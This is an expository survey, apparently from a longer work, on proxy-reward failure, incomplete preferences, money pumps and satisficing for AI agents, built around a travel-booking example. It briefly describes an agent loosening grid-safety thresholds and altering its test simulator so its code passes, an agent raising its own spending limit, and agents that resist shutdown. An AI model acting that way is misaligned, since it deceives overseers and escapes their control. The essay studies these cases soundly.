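Suppose a traveller asks an agent to make a trip as comfortable as possible and doesn't mention money. Let *x* be the amount the agent spends on comfort and *y* the balance left in the traveller's account, both in thousands of dollars. The traveller starts with $6,000, so *x* + *y* can be at most 6. The agent can also borrow, so *y* can go below zero. Suppose the traveller's true utility is

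$$U(x,y)=10-8\cdot 2^{-x}-8\cdot 2^{-y}.$$

Each extra $1,000 of comfort adds half as much utility as the previous $1,000, and the same goes for savings. The proxy is *x* alone.

| Spent on comfort (the proxy) | Balance | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $6,000 | 1.9 |
| $1,000 | $5,000 | 5.8 |
| $3,000 | $3,000 | 8.0 |
| $5,000 | $1,000 | 5.8 |
| $6,000 | $0 | 1.9 |
| $8,000 | −$2,000 | −22.0 |
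| $10,000 | −$4,000 | −118.0 |

Spending the first $3,000 brings the traveller to the best possible state, and spending the next $3,000 undoes the whole gain. After that, each further $1,000 of debt roughly doubles the damage. The proxy rises the whole time, so anyone tracking only comfort sees steady improvement. The agent stops when it runs out of credit, because that is the lower limit on *y*. The traveller ends at −22 with a credit limit of $2,000 and at −118 with a limit of $4,000.

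Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem describes when this happens in general. For any level of utility *u*, consider the possible states that are at least that good:

$$\{s : C(s)\le 0 \text{ and } U(s)\ge u\}.$$

Suppose this set is *compact* for every *u*, which roughly means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than *u*. Then optimizing any proxy that omits at least one attribute eventually brings true utility down to *u* or below, however low *u* is, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. In the trip example, the agent needs about $3,800 of credit to push the traveller's utility below −100. Conversely, if the set isn't compact for some *u*, a robot can optimize at least one incomplete proxy without this guaranteed loss.

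To explain which preferences lead to this result, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use an attribute's *sensitivity*, the utility gained from a small increase in the attribute divided by the resources the increase uses. The sets are compact if three conditions hold, all of which the trip meets: as an attribute grows, its sensitivity never rises and eventually approaches zero; utility and resource use are both sums of a separate term for each attribute; and each further unit of any attribute uses at least some fixed amount of resources.

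The theorem doesn't apply if the traveller's utility is 2*x* + *y*. A dollar of comfort is then always worth two dollars of savings, and the traveller benefits however much the agent borrows. Few people have preferences like that, but the example shows that the harm depends on diminishing returns as well as on the omission.

Even with diminishing returns, the harm can be modest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The best state sets each attribute to 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy contains only revenue and engagement, the system raises both to about 7.1 and lets the other two fall to zero, for a total of 14.1, or about 70% of the best possible.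 The other two stop at zero because the constraint squares each attribute, so making one negative would free no resources.

### Mentioning everything isn't enough

A proxy can also include every attribute but weigh them badly. The philosopher Neth (2026) criticized the original model for leaving out such proxies, and Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) extended it to cover them in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They consider the states in which no attribute can increase unless another decreases. If a person finds any of these states terrible, some proxy that rises with every attribute still leads to that state. For example, a restaurant agent whose proxy includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

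On the trip, though, the weights would have to be very wrong to do much damage. An agent that gives comfort four times its proper weight spends $4,000 instead of $3,000, and utility falls only from 8 to 7.5. To end up $2,000 in debt, it would have to give comfort 1,024 times its proper weight. Mentioning money, even with a rough weight, therefore removes most of the danger in this example. Cross and colleagues prove that harmful proxies exist, but they don't estimate how likely an AI's training is to produce one.

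### Two remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two ways to prevent the loss. One is to have the agent keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. Any increase in a suitable proxy is then an equal increase in true utility. This is safe, but it can leave the agent with nothing to do. On the trip, the agent can't spend any of the $6,000, so it can't buy anything. If the traveller also has $1,000 in expiring travel vouchers, the agent can spend those and raise utility from 1.9 to 5.9.

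This remedy also assumes that the agent can identify the omitted attributes and hold them constant, which is the problem Armstrong raised. (Impact penalties, which discourage changes in general, are an attempt to do without a full list.)

The other remedy is for the person to check on the robot at regular intervals and either change its goal or switch it off. This alone guarantees nothing, because before the first check the robot could destroy a huge amount of something valuable for a tiny gain in the proxy. The only sure way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it doesn't waste resources and reduces an omitted attribute only as far as the gain in the proxy requires. They then prove that if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, any small enough change that raises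 the proxy also raises true utility.

At the start of the trip, a dollar adds 64 times as much utility when the agent spends it on comfort as when it stays in the account. Once the agent has spent $3,000, the two are equal. A traveller who checks after every $1,000 can stop the agent at that point, while one who first checks after $10,000 finds a utility of −118. The guarantee therefore requires the agent to work slowly compared with how often the person checks, and not to interfere with the person's ability to change its goal.

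The two remedies work best together. At each step, the person lets the robot trade off only the most and the least sensitive attributes while it holds the others fixed. Under the model's assumptions, this process leads to the best possible state, which neither remedy guarantees alone. The person doesn't have to describe all their preferences in advance, but they do have to keep track at every step of which attributes matter most and least.

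### What does a task have to limit?

People might call a task "limited" because it offers few options, takes little optimization, ends quickly or has reversible effects. None of these is enough by itself to limit the harm.

Limiting an agent to a few options helps only if somebody examines every option. Cross and colleagues describe an agent that controls two railway switches, which it can leave in only four positions, one of which causes a crash. The agent's values match the human ones for the other three positions, but it gives the crash the highest score, so it crashes the trains. Armstrong's AI also has four outputs.

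It can, however, reduce how much the agent has to be told. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study how much information about a person's preferences a fixed goal must contain before a very capable agent can safely pursue it. In their model, the number of bits is at least

$$\frac{D}{p}.$$

Here *p* measures how attainable outcomes are. Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and *p* is the largest of these averages. *D* grows with the gap between the lowest acceptable result and the result of pursuing an arbitrary goal. If those results are 0.5 and 0.01 on a scale that runs up to 1, *D* is about 2.3 bits.

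When *p* is one in a million, the goal must contain at least 2.3 million bits, because most of the good outcomes its designer had in mind will turn out to be impossible and the goal has to cover the alternatives. If the agent can certainly bring about at least one outcome, such as booking a particular fare, *p* is 1 and the minimum falls to 2.3 bits, though more may be needed. The formula assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. Marklund and colleagues get a similar formula when outcomes fall into known groups of equal value, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalization for later work.

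Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law. Suppose designers penalize an agent for moving away from a harmless default behaviour. Then, as long as some equally good defaults can turn out better than others, even a tiny amount of information about preferences can produce a goal that beats the default, provided the agent doesn't pursue it too hard. In their example, a coding agent manages an energy grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. A very capable agent might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that its code still passes. An agent that made random changes would probably never get one accepted.

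The result guarantees only that some goal works at some level of effort. In the trip example, the agent should spend $3,000, but it can't work that out from the proxy. If the $6,000 is next month's rent and savings matter a hundred times as much to the traveller, spending even one dollar does harm. Limiting effort helps only if the goal already includes what matters most at the start.

**Short duration.** In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, harm depends on how much the robot changes the world, which depends on its speed as well as on time. An agent with a payment card can spend $10,000 in a second. A time limit helps if it gives someone a chance to check on the agent before it has changed too much. It doesn't limit effects that continue after the task ends, such as a debt.

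Nothing in the model prevents the robot from returning to an earlier state if the person gives it a better goal, but true utility can fall without limit in the meantime. Reversibility therefore protects the person only if they notice the problem in time and can bear the harm until the agent undoes it. Armstrong's argument implies that the reversal must also restore the things people care about. For example, refunding a traveller's fare doesn't make up for missing their sister's wedding.

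The theorem suggests limiting the harm more directly by raising the floors. If the traveller gives the agent a card with a $5,000 limit and no other access to money, the worst outcome from overspending is a utility of 5.8, which is still better than the 1.9 at the start. The agent doesn't need to know how the traveller feels about debt, but whoever sets the limit has to know that money is at stake and roughly how much the traveller can afford to lose. The card also doesn't protect privacy, since the agent could still give a hotel the traveller's passport details unnecessarily. Each thing the agent can affect needs its own limit, so restricting what it can affect reduces the number of limits needed.

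In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky makes a similar case for giving a task-directed AI only the powers its task requires, but he points out two difficulties. First, more resources and better abilities help with almost any goal, so a capable agent has a reason to acquire them. Second, a general-purpose AI doesn't think about cars and planes in separate modules that its builders could set to different levels. A spending limit avoids the second difficulty because it restricts what the agent can do with money, whatever it is able to think about. The first difficulty remains, because an agent that can fill in a credit application can raise its own limit.

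## How should an agent choose when preferences are incomplete?

A spending limit caps what an agent can lose, but the agent still has to choose something within the limit. So far the traveller has always preferred one option to another or found them equally good, even if the agent didn't know which. But real travellers sometimes have incomplete preferences, which means they neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good.

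Suppose an agent has found two holidays that fit a traveller's dates and budget, a diving trip and a safari. The agent asks which the traveller would rather take, and the traveller can't say. The philosopher Seamus Bradley uses this pair in *Pick the sugar* as an example of goods that someone may find impossible to compare.

The traveller may have a preference that they haven't worked out yet. Perhaps they get seasick and haven't thought about the boat, in which case a question about boats will help. But they may also have no preference to discover, because they love both reefs and elephants and have never settled how much of one is worth how much of the other. A person's preferences are *incomplete* if, for some pair of options, they prefer neither and don't find the two equally good. Asking can't reveal a preference the person doesn't have. If the agent keeps asking, the traveller will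 probably give an answer eventually, but perhaps only to stop the questions.

### Why a gap isn't a tie

The usual argument that such gaps exist relies on making one option slightly better. If the traveller found the two trips exactly equally good, taking $10 off the safari would make it the better choice, because the discounted safari is better than the full-price one, which is as good as the diving trip. Yet many people would still be undecided after the discount. They can't have found the original trips equally good, and they didn't prefer either one, so their preferences have a gap.

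The best-known example of incomplete preferences comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, and the Uehiro Centre's *Nudges and Incomplete Preferences* (2022) retells it. Someone doesn't prefer a career in philosophy to one in law, or law to philosophy, and slightly improving one of the careers doesn't change that. Bales, Cohen and Handfield describe a more painful case in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (2014). A person can save their mother from a flood or their father from an avalanche, but not both. They then remember that the government offers free grief counselling only to relatives of flood victims. They would like the counselling, but it doesn't help them decide whom to save. The same thing happens with trivial choices. Someone who can't decide between bowling and a picnic doesn't have to go bowling just because the tram to the picnic now costs ten cents more.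 Bales and colleagues conclude that incomplete preferences can be perfectly rational.

Chang thinks that options like these can be related in a fourth way besides better, worse and equal. She calls this relation *parity*, which Bales and colleagues describe as a kind of rough equality. On this reading, the traveller has compared the trips and found them on a par. *Hard Choices Made Harder* distinguishes parity, which is a relation between the values of two things, from ambivalence, which is a state of mind. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) contrasts incompleteness with another interpretation, that it's indeterminate what the person prefers. An agent booking a holiday can usually ignore this dispute, because a $10 discount won't settle the choice on any of these readings.

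The small-improvement test can rule out a tie, but it can't distinguish a missing preference from an undiscovered one, and that limitation matters more to the agent. A traveller who is going to hate the boat, but doesn't know it yet, would also still be undecided after a $10 discount. To distinguish the two cases, the agent has to supply information (the size of the boat, the hours in the jeep, the vaccinations) and see whether it helps the traveller choose. If the traveller knows everything they want to know and still can't choose, a missing preference is the more likely explanation, though the agent can't be certain.

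Many systems that learn preferences don't let people say that they can't compare two options. Developers of language models, for example, commonly show people two answers and ask which is better. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a person who has to choose between options they can't compare will look irrational to the system learning from them. In the paper's model, the person combines two utility functions with a weight that varies from one occasion to the next, so they might choose diving on Monday and the safari on Thursday.

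An agent can easily mistake the changing answers for errors and conclude that the trips are almost equally good, since people make the most errors when options are close. It will then expect a small discount to settle the choice, but a small discount doesn't do so when there is a gap in the person's preferences. The agent could avoid this mistake by accepting "I can't compare them" as an answer. It could also ask how large a discount on the safari would settle the choice, which gives a rough idea of how wide the gap is. Karni and Vierø (2021) develop formal measures of incompleteness and ways to elicit them that give people a reason to answer honestly.

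### Several utility functions instead of one

A single utility function can't represent a gap in a person's preferences, because for any two numbers, either they are equal or one is larger. The economist Robert Aumann gave the first systematic treatment of expected utility without completeness in 1962. According to *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021), he found completeness hard to accept even as an ideal of rationality, let alone as a description of how people behave.

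The standard solution is to use a set *U* of utility functions and let each of them have a veto. The person finds *x* at least as good as *y* exactly when every function in the set agrees:

$$x\succsim y\iff u(x)\ge u(y)\quad\text{for all }u\in U.$$

If one function ranks *x* higher and another ranks *y* higher, the person has a gap between *x* and *y*. This explains why taking $10 off the safari doesn't close the traveller's gap. Suppose one of the traveller's functions gives great weight to reefs and the other to wildlife. The discount raises the safari's score a little under both, but the function that favours reefs still ranks the diving trip well ahead.

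Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) showed when this approach works for gambles. Their theorem, which *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) extends, gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a preference between gambles *p* and *q* to have the form

$$p\succsim q\iff \mathbb{E}_p[u]\ge\mathbb{E}_q[u]\quad\text{for all }u\in U.$$

The preference must be transitive and continuous, and it must satisfy *independence*: if the person prefers *p* to *q*, they also prefer a coin toss between *p* and any third gamble to a coin toss between *q* and that same gamble. These are the usual conditions of expected utility theory, without completeness. The agent can still calculate expected utilities, but it must do so for each utility function, and it may call one gamble better only if all the functions agree.

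An agent can store this set and calculate with it just as it does with the set of plausible utility functions, but the two sets mean different things. The plausible functions reflect the agent's lack of knowledge, and one of them is the person's true utility function. If the person's preferences have a gap, no single function is the true one, so the agent can't try to keep "regret by the person's true utility function" small.

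### Four rules, three holidays

Suppose $u_1$ favours reefs and $u_2$ favours wildlife. The agent has also found a third option, a coastal lodge with a modest reef and a small game reserve.

| Option | Score under $u_1$ | Score under $u_2$ | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: diving trip | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B: safari | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| C: coastal lodge | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

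The economist Amartya Sen recommends choosing a *maximal* option, one that no other option beats. It doesn't have to be at least as good as all the others, since with incomplete preferences there may be no such option. The diving trip beats the lodge under $u_1$ but loses to it under $u_2$, and the safari does the opposite. No option beats another under both functions, so all three are maximal and the rule leaves the agent with all of them.

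The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule, *E-admissibility*, is stricter. It allows an option only if some weighting of the two functions makes that option best. If $u_1$ has weight *w* and $u_2$ has weight 1 − *w*, the diving trip scores 10*w*, the safari 10(1 − *w*) and the lodge 4. Either the diving trip or the safari scores at least 5 at every weight, so the lodge is never best and the rule excludes it. If the lodge scored 6 under both functions, it would be best for weights between 0.4 and 0.6, even though it isn't best under $u_1$ or $u_2$ alone.

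*Maximin*, the rule of choosing the option with the highest worst score, selects the lodge because its worst score is 4, while the others can score 0. Minimax regret also selects the lodge because its largest regret is 6, compared with 10 for the others.

So two rules recommend the lodge, and Levi's rule forbids it. There is a good argument for Levi's rule. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the diving trip and the safari. The expected score is 5 under both $u_1$ and $u_2$, so both functions rank the coin toss above the lodge. If coin tosses count as options, the lodge isn't even maximal.

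But the toss is better only on average. Once the coin lands, the result scores 0 on one of the functions. Whether this matters for an agent that must be safe for either person depends on whom the functions describe.

If the two functions are guesses about one traveller, booking either specialist trip could give them a holiday they value at nothing, while the lodge guarantees a score of 4. Asking would be better still, because the answer lets the agent book a trip that scores 10, provided the inconvenience of asking takes away less than the 6 points gained. If the functions belong to a couple who will travel together, the agent has nothing left to ask, and the lodge is the only booking that gives them both something. A coin toss between the specialist trips would be fair but would leave one of them with nothing.

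The lodge's advantage is weakest when both functions belong to one traveller who can't compare reefs with wildlife. This traveller doesn't prefer the lodge to the diving trip, so booking the diving trip isn't a mistake, and asking more questions wouldn't have shown it to be one. The agent can offer all three options and let the traveller pick.

Often an agent can't tell which of these situations it is in. If a score of 0 would be unacceptable to someone, the lodge is the only booking that is safe in all of them. But an agent that follows Levi's rule rejects the lodge, because the rule keeps only options that could be best, and the lodge isn't best for anybody.

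Maximin and minimax regret also have a weakness, because they assume that the agent can compare scores across the two functions. Multiplying every score under $u_2$ by ten doesn't change the preferences it represents, but the largest regrets become 100 for the diving trip, 10 for the safari and 60 for the lodge, so minimax regret now recommends the safari. Adding 20 to each score instead also preserves the preferences, but the lowest scores become 10 for the diving trip, 0 for the safari and 4 for the lodge, so maximin recommends the diving trip. Neither change affects maximality or E-admissibility.

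We could compare the losses with the fares because they were all in dollars, but there may be no common unit for reefs and elephants. An agent that chooses one has made a trade-off that the traveller couldn't, and should at least tell them so.

### Staying put

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a rule that avoids comparing the two scales. In Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory*, which first appeared in 1986, a person accepts an alternative only if they prefer it to the status quo. Bewley was writing about people with incomplete beliefs, so he used a set of probabilities instead of a set of utility functions, but the rule carries over. The agent may change from *s* to *x* only if

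$$u(x)>u(s)\quad\text{for every }u\in U.$$

This is Bewley's *inertia* assumption. Suppose the traveller has no booking yet, and staying at home scores 1 under both functions. The diving trip and the safari would each lower one score to 0. The lodge raises both scores to 4, so the agent books it. After that, it won't exchange the lodge for either of the other trips.

The agent would have kept whichever trip the traveller already held a ticket for, whether diving or the safari. This rule protects people from changes they might object to, but it also lets whoever made the first booking decide the outcome.

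Inertia can also paralyse the agent. If the lodge is full, the agent books nothing, even though the traveller asked for a holiday and would have enjoyed either of the other trips. Adding a function to the set can block more changes but can never unblock one, and a single function that puts saving money above everything else can block every purchase. *Why Not Subagents?* describes the same mechanism using two subagents who choose pizza toppings and can each veto a trade. They reject any change that is worse for one of them, even if it is only slightly worse for that one and much better for the other.

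Manski also points out, in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, that a society that always defers to the status quo may never learn how good the alternatives are. An agent has the same problem if it rebooks last year's hotel every summer because it can't be sure the traveller would like a different one.

An agent can reduce paralysis by requiring less agreement among possible views of what a person cares about when less is at stake. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, proposes that a person's preferences are indeterminate only when their confidence in the relevant beliefs is too low for the stakes of the decision. An agent could treat tastes in a similar way. It can ignore far-fetched views of what a traveller might care about when it buys a $15 airport lunch, but it should consider many more of them when it spends $6,000 on a holiday. Someone must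 still decide how quickly the required confidence rises with the stakes, and a badly chosen threshold will leave the agent either paralysed or taking too much risk.

### Should the agent always take the extra dollar?

Gaps in a person's preferences cause a different problem when the agent doesn't know what each option contains. *Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) describes two closed boxes, one holding item A and the other item B, with a fair coin toss deciding which goes where. The person prefers neither item, and adding a dollar to either one wouldn't change that. Another toss decides which box gets an extra dollar, and the person sees it go into the right-hand box.

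| | If A is in the right box | If B is in the right box |
|---|---|---|
| Take the right box | A and $1 | B and $1 |
| Take the left box | B | A |

Everyone agrees that the person may take the right box. The puzzle is whether they have to.

There is a simple argument that they do. Each box offers a 50% chance of A and a 50% chance of B, and the right box also has a dollar in it. Hare builds a theory on this idea, *prospectism*, which permits an action only if it has the highest expected utility on some coherent way of completing the person's preferences. Every such completion ranks A with a dollar above A alone, and B with a dollar above B alone, so the right box has the higher expected utility on all of them. Prospectism is very close to Levi's rule. Representing the preferences by a set of utility functions gives the same result, because the right box has the higher expected utility on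 every function in the set.

On the other hand, if the person could look inside, they would see either A and a dollar in the right box and B in the left, or B and a dollar in the right box and A in the left. They wouldn't prefer the right box in either case. They already know this, so it's hard to see why they must choose the right box without looking.

Bales and colleagues defend a principle called *Competitiveness*, under which an action is permissible if, however the world turns out, its result is no worse than any alternative's. Taking the left box passes this test, so they reject prospectism.

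They also argue against the idea that the dollar must decide the matter because it is the only difference between the boxes. Suppose someone has lost all their clothes in a fire, and a charity offers them one of two boxes. A coin toss determined which box holds a voucher for a suit shop and which holds one for a casual clothing shop. The right box also contains a dollar. If the coin landed heads, the casual voucher is in the left box, and both boxes also contain a suit. The person would by far prefer to get a casual voucher together with a suit, and only the left box can contain both. So the person should clearly take the left box, even though the chances of each voucher and of a suit, counted separately, are the same for both boxes and the dollar favours the right one.

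This example shows that the agent has to compare whole outcomes instead of counting their parts. It doesn't refute prospectism, though, since a strong enough preference for the casual voucher with a suit gives the left box the higher expected utility as well.

Bales and colleagues also object that, under prospectism, the dollar settles the choice only when the odds are almost even. They replace the coin with a die, so that A is in the right box only if the die lands on six. Prospectism then allows either box, which they find surprising because the dollar was decisive with the coin. With the scores for the diving trip and the safari, and a dollar worth 0.1 points, the right box wins under both functions only if the chance that it holds A is between 49.5% and 50.5%. A supporter of prospectism can reply that uneven odds are a real difference, because the function that scores A higher now also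 scores the left box higher, since that box is more likely to hold A. But an agent will rarely know the odds to within half a percentage point.

In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend taking the dollar. They first answer the argument from full information. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two gambles pays A plus a dollar and which pays A alone. The person knows they will prefer one gamble's result once the coin has landed, but they should still be indifferent between the gambles before it lands. So people shouldn't always adopt in advance the attitudes they know they will have later.

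They then answer a second argument, that people should care only about final outcomes and that taking the dollar can't lead to an outcome the person prefers. In their example, a person has a gap between becoming a lawyer, which pays better, and becoming a poet, which is more fulfilling. One gamble makes them a lawyer on heads and a poet on tails. The other does the reverse and adds a dollar to the salary. Taking heads and tails together, the two gambles are equal in fulfilment and the second is better in money, so nothing the person cares about in the outcomes counts against taking the dollar.

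Francis and Gustafsson's direct argument for taking the dollar rests on three assumptions. The first is that preferences should be transitive. The second, the *sure-thing principle*, is that someone who would prefer a gamble whichever way some event turns out should also prefer it before they know which way. The third is that people should judge gambles by the chances of each outcome, at least when all the outcomes in the choice can be compared. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) also argues for using stochastic dominance to compare gambles even when some outcomes can't be compared.

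The dispute is unresolved and may remain so, because according to *Hard Choices Made Harder*, no decision theory can satisfy all of a handful of individually plausible constraints on choices like these. Philosophers disagree about whether taking the left box is permissible, but they all allow taking the right one, so an agent acting for someone else can take the right box and get the dollar without resolving the dispute.

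### Losing money one swap at a time

The oldest worry about incomplete preferences is that other people can exploit an agent that has them. Suppose the traveller holds a ticket for the safari and has no preference between the safari and the diving trip, even if $20 were added to either one.

1. A travel company offers to exchange the safari for the diving trip at no charge. The agent doesn't prefer either trip, so it accepts.
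2. The company offers to change the booking back for $20. The agent doesn't prefer the diving trip to the safari minus $20, so it accepts again.

The traveller now has the ticket they started with and $20 less. The company can repeat the offers, and after ten rounds the traveller has lost $200. This is a *money pump*, a series of trades that are each acceptable but together leave the trader worse off. If the traveller had found the trips equally good, the agent would have refused to pay $20 to switch between them.

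Some AI safety researchers use arguments like this to predict that advanced AI agents will have complete preferences and act as if maximizing a utility function. The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes this in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). In the example, the agent could refuse either offer without acting against any preference. He suggests that an agent should never choose anything it likes strictly less than an option it has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has exchanged the safari for the diving trip can't then accept the safari minus $20, so it keeps the diving trip.

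Johan Gustafsson has constructed a harder version, in which careful reasoning itself leads the agent to pay. The traveller again starts with the safari, and the agent knows in advance that it will get up to four offers:

1. Keep the safari, pay $10, and the offers stop.
2. Keep the safari, pay $20, and the offers stop.
3. Take the diving trip at no charge, and the offers stop.
4. Keep the safari at no charge, or take the diving trip and pay $10.

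The agent reasons backwards from the last offer. At the fourth offer it has a gap, so it might choose either option. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave the traveller with the diving trip minus $10, which is worse than the free diving trip, and couldn't lead to anything they prefer, so a cautious agent would accept it. This means that at the second offer the agent is choosing between the safari minus $20 and the diving trip. It has a gap there too, so it might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore cost $20 instead of $10, and couldn't lead to anything the traveller prefers. So the agent pays $10 immediately, although it could have kept the safari for free by refusing every offer.

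Thornley's policy prevents this. An agent that has refused to pay $10 won't pay $20, and one that has refused the free diving trip won't pay $10 for it. Refusing the first offer can now lead only to a free safari or a free diving trip, so the agent has no reason to pay. Thornley also shows that the policy never makes the agent act against a strict preference, provided its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers. The policy could do so only if every later option were worse than something the agent had turned down, and an agent that plans ahead would have avoided that position.

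Gustafsson's argument assumes that only the options still available should matter, so two agents that face the same options for the same traveller shouldn't choose differently because of what each refused earlier. Thornley's policy violates this assumption. But it seems quite reasonable for an agent to remember what it has given up on a client's behalf. Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge that money-pump arguments against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against circular preferences.

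The more practical difficulty is that the agent can't always foresee which options will remain. Suppose it exchanges the safari for the diving trip, the diving company goes bankrupt, and the only remaining holiday is the safari at $20 more. The policy forbids that booking, but having no holiday is also worse than the safari the agent gave up, so the policy no longer helps the agent choose. The agent should book the safari if the traveller still prefers it to staying at home. The $20 loss comes from not foreseeing the bankruptcy, so it isn't evidence of a defect in the traveller's preferences.

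In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Petersen develops this kind of reply into a formal rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*. The agent compares complete plans, rules out any that are worse than another available plan, and chooses freely among the rest. At later steps, it also avoids any plan that is worse than one available earlier. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty.

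Petersen argues that an agent can avoid exploitation without gradually settling every gap in its preferences, provided it knows what options it might face. This answers the objection that the agent might end up behaving as if its preferences were complete. He gives the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay. If the agent meets options it hadn't imagined, it may settle some gaps, but Petersen proves that the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far this can go.

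The AI researcher John Wentworth disputed this answer in the discussion below *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, arguing that once the agent has chosen a plan, it acts just as an agent with complete preferences would. Thornley wanted to use gaps in preferences to build AI agents that neither prevent nor cause their own shutdown. Wentworth thought that, for this purpose, the agent's actual behaviour mattered more than which plans it could have chosen at the start. Petersen agreed that having several permissible plans isn't enough to make an agent accept shutdown, and said that Thornley's proposal adds further requirements for that reason.

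A traveller usually wants the agent to stick to its holiday plan, since reconsidering every morning whether to see reefs or elephants would run up cancellation fees. But the traveller may call the night before the trip to say they have decided. An agent that only protects its chosen plan could treat that call as an obstacle, even though the call supplies the preference that was missing when the agent made the plan.

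## Is aiming for a good enough result safer than aiming for the best?

Under most of the rules so far, an agent picks the best option, or the one that could fall least far short of it. An agent can also settle for an option that is good enough. A traveller might say, "Anything up to $800 will do, counting my time." The agent then doesn't have to find the best fare, so it may need to know less about the traveller. It also has less reason to search for strange plans that score well only because its goal has a mistake in it. These advantages are separate, because an agent using a rule that tolerates large errors about someone's preferences can still choose a harmful plan.

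### From Simon to robust satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term *satisficing* in the 1950s. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes Simon's satisficer as setting a level of aspiration, looking through the options one at a time and taking the first that meets it. Suppose the agent guesses that *v*, the value of the traveller's hour, is $40. Fare A then has a total cost of $560, B $500 and C $600. With a limit of $800, an agent that looks at A first books it without looking at B. With a limit of $550, it rejects A and goes on to B.

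Simon recommended satisficing because people don't have the time or mental capacity to find the best option. That is a weak reason for a computer to stop at the first of three fares. *What Makes a Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2010) argues that the necessary information may not exist. In its example, a 17-year-old choosing a college can list everything that matters, weight each item and score each college. But the weights may be wrong because people change, and nobody can predict whether the student will get along with a roommate, so more computing power wouldn't help.

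Schwartz and colleagues recommend *robust satisficing*, which means deciding what would be good enough, then choosing the option that stays good enough over the widest range of errors. Suppose a student is choosing between Brown, which has three biologists in the student's field, and Swarthmore, which has one. If a biologist leaves, the student at Brown still has someone to study with. If Brown also has excellent programmes in music and molecular biology, the student's interests can change further before the choice becomes a bad one. Schwartz and colleagues point out that this comparison doesn't require any probabilities.

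The formal version is Ben-Haim's *info-gap decision theory*, which people have applied to problems from truss design to monetary policy. Let *û* be the agent's best guess at the person's utility function, *U*(α) all the utility functions within an error of α from that guess, and *r* the lowest acceptable utility. The robustness of option *x* is

$$\hat\alpha(x)=\max\{\alpha\ge 0:\;u(x)\ge r\ \text{ for every }u\in U(\alpha)\}.$$

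This is the largest error in the assumed utilities at which the option is still certain to meet the threshold. With the fares, the only unknown is *v*, and the threshold is a limit *T* on total cost. Overestimating *v* does no harm, because a lower *v* makes every fare's total lower. The tolerated error is therefore

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{T-\text{price}}{\text{hours}}-40.$$

| Fare | Total if v = 40 | Tolerated error, limit $800 | Tolerated error, limit $1,200 |
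|---|---|---|---|
| A | $560 | $27 | $71 |
| B | $500 | $50 | $117 |
| C | $600 | $40 | $120 |

With a limit of $800, the agent books B, which stays within the limit even if an hour of the traveller's time is worth $90. With a limit of $1,200, it books C.

### Choosing the limit

A more relaxed traveller ends up with the most expensive ticket, C, once the limit rises above $1,100, which is what both B and C cost in total when an hour is worth $140. B and C reach a lower limit at values of *v* where B is cheaper in total, so the rule chooses B, but they reach a higher limit at values where C is cheaper, so it chooses C. The rule picks the ticket that suits the most impatient traveller the limit can accommodate, who may be quite unlike the traveller the agent thinks it is working for.

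C's extra robustness is small compared with what the agent gives up for it. C stays within the $1,200 limit until an hour is worth $160, while B does so until about $157, and between those values B exceeds the limit by at most $20. The agent has little reason to expect an hour to be worth that much, and if its guess of $40 is right, C is $100 worse than B.

That could make sense if something terrible happened at $1,200. A patient may need a certain dose, and a company may go bankrupt below a certain balance. But if the traveller named the limit because it sounded generous, the outcome doesn't suddenly get much worse at that point, and the limit shouldn't decide between B and C. The agent should find out what happens just beyond a limit before relying on it.

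Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a more modest use of the rule that avoids the problem. The agent would rule out any option that isn't robustly satisfactory, but could choose among the rest on other grounds. Suppose the agent requires a fare to stay within the limit when travel time is valued at up to $75.80 an hour, the top of the FAA's range for business trips. With a limit of $800, only B and C pass. With a limit of $1,200, all three pass. The agent can then choose by its best guess, which favours B in both cases.

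### Is it just worst-case reasoning?

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has argued for years that info-gap theory is much less novel than its supporters believe. Sniedovich (2011), in *A Classical Decision Theoretic Perspective on Worst-Case Analysis*, shows that its robustness model is a form of maximin. In the maximin version, the agent chooses an option *x* together with an error α, and an adversary chooses any utility function in *U*(α). The agent scores α if *x* still meets the threshold and zero if it doesn't. The agent's best guaranteed score is the robustness of the most robust option.

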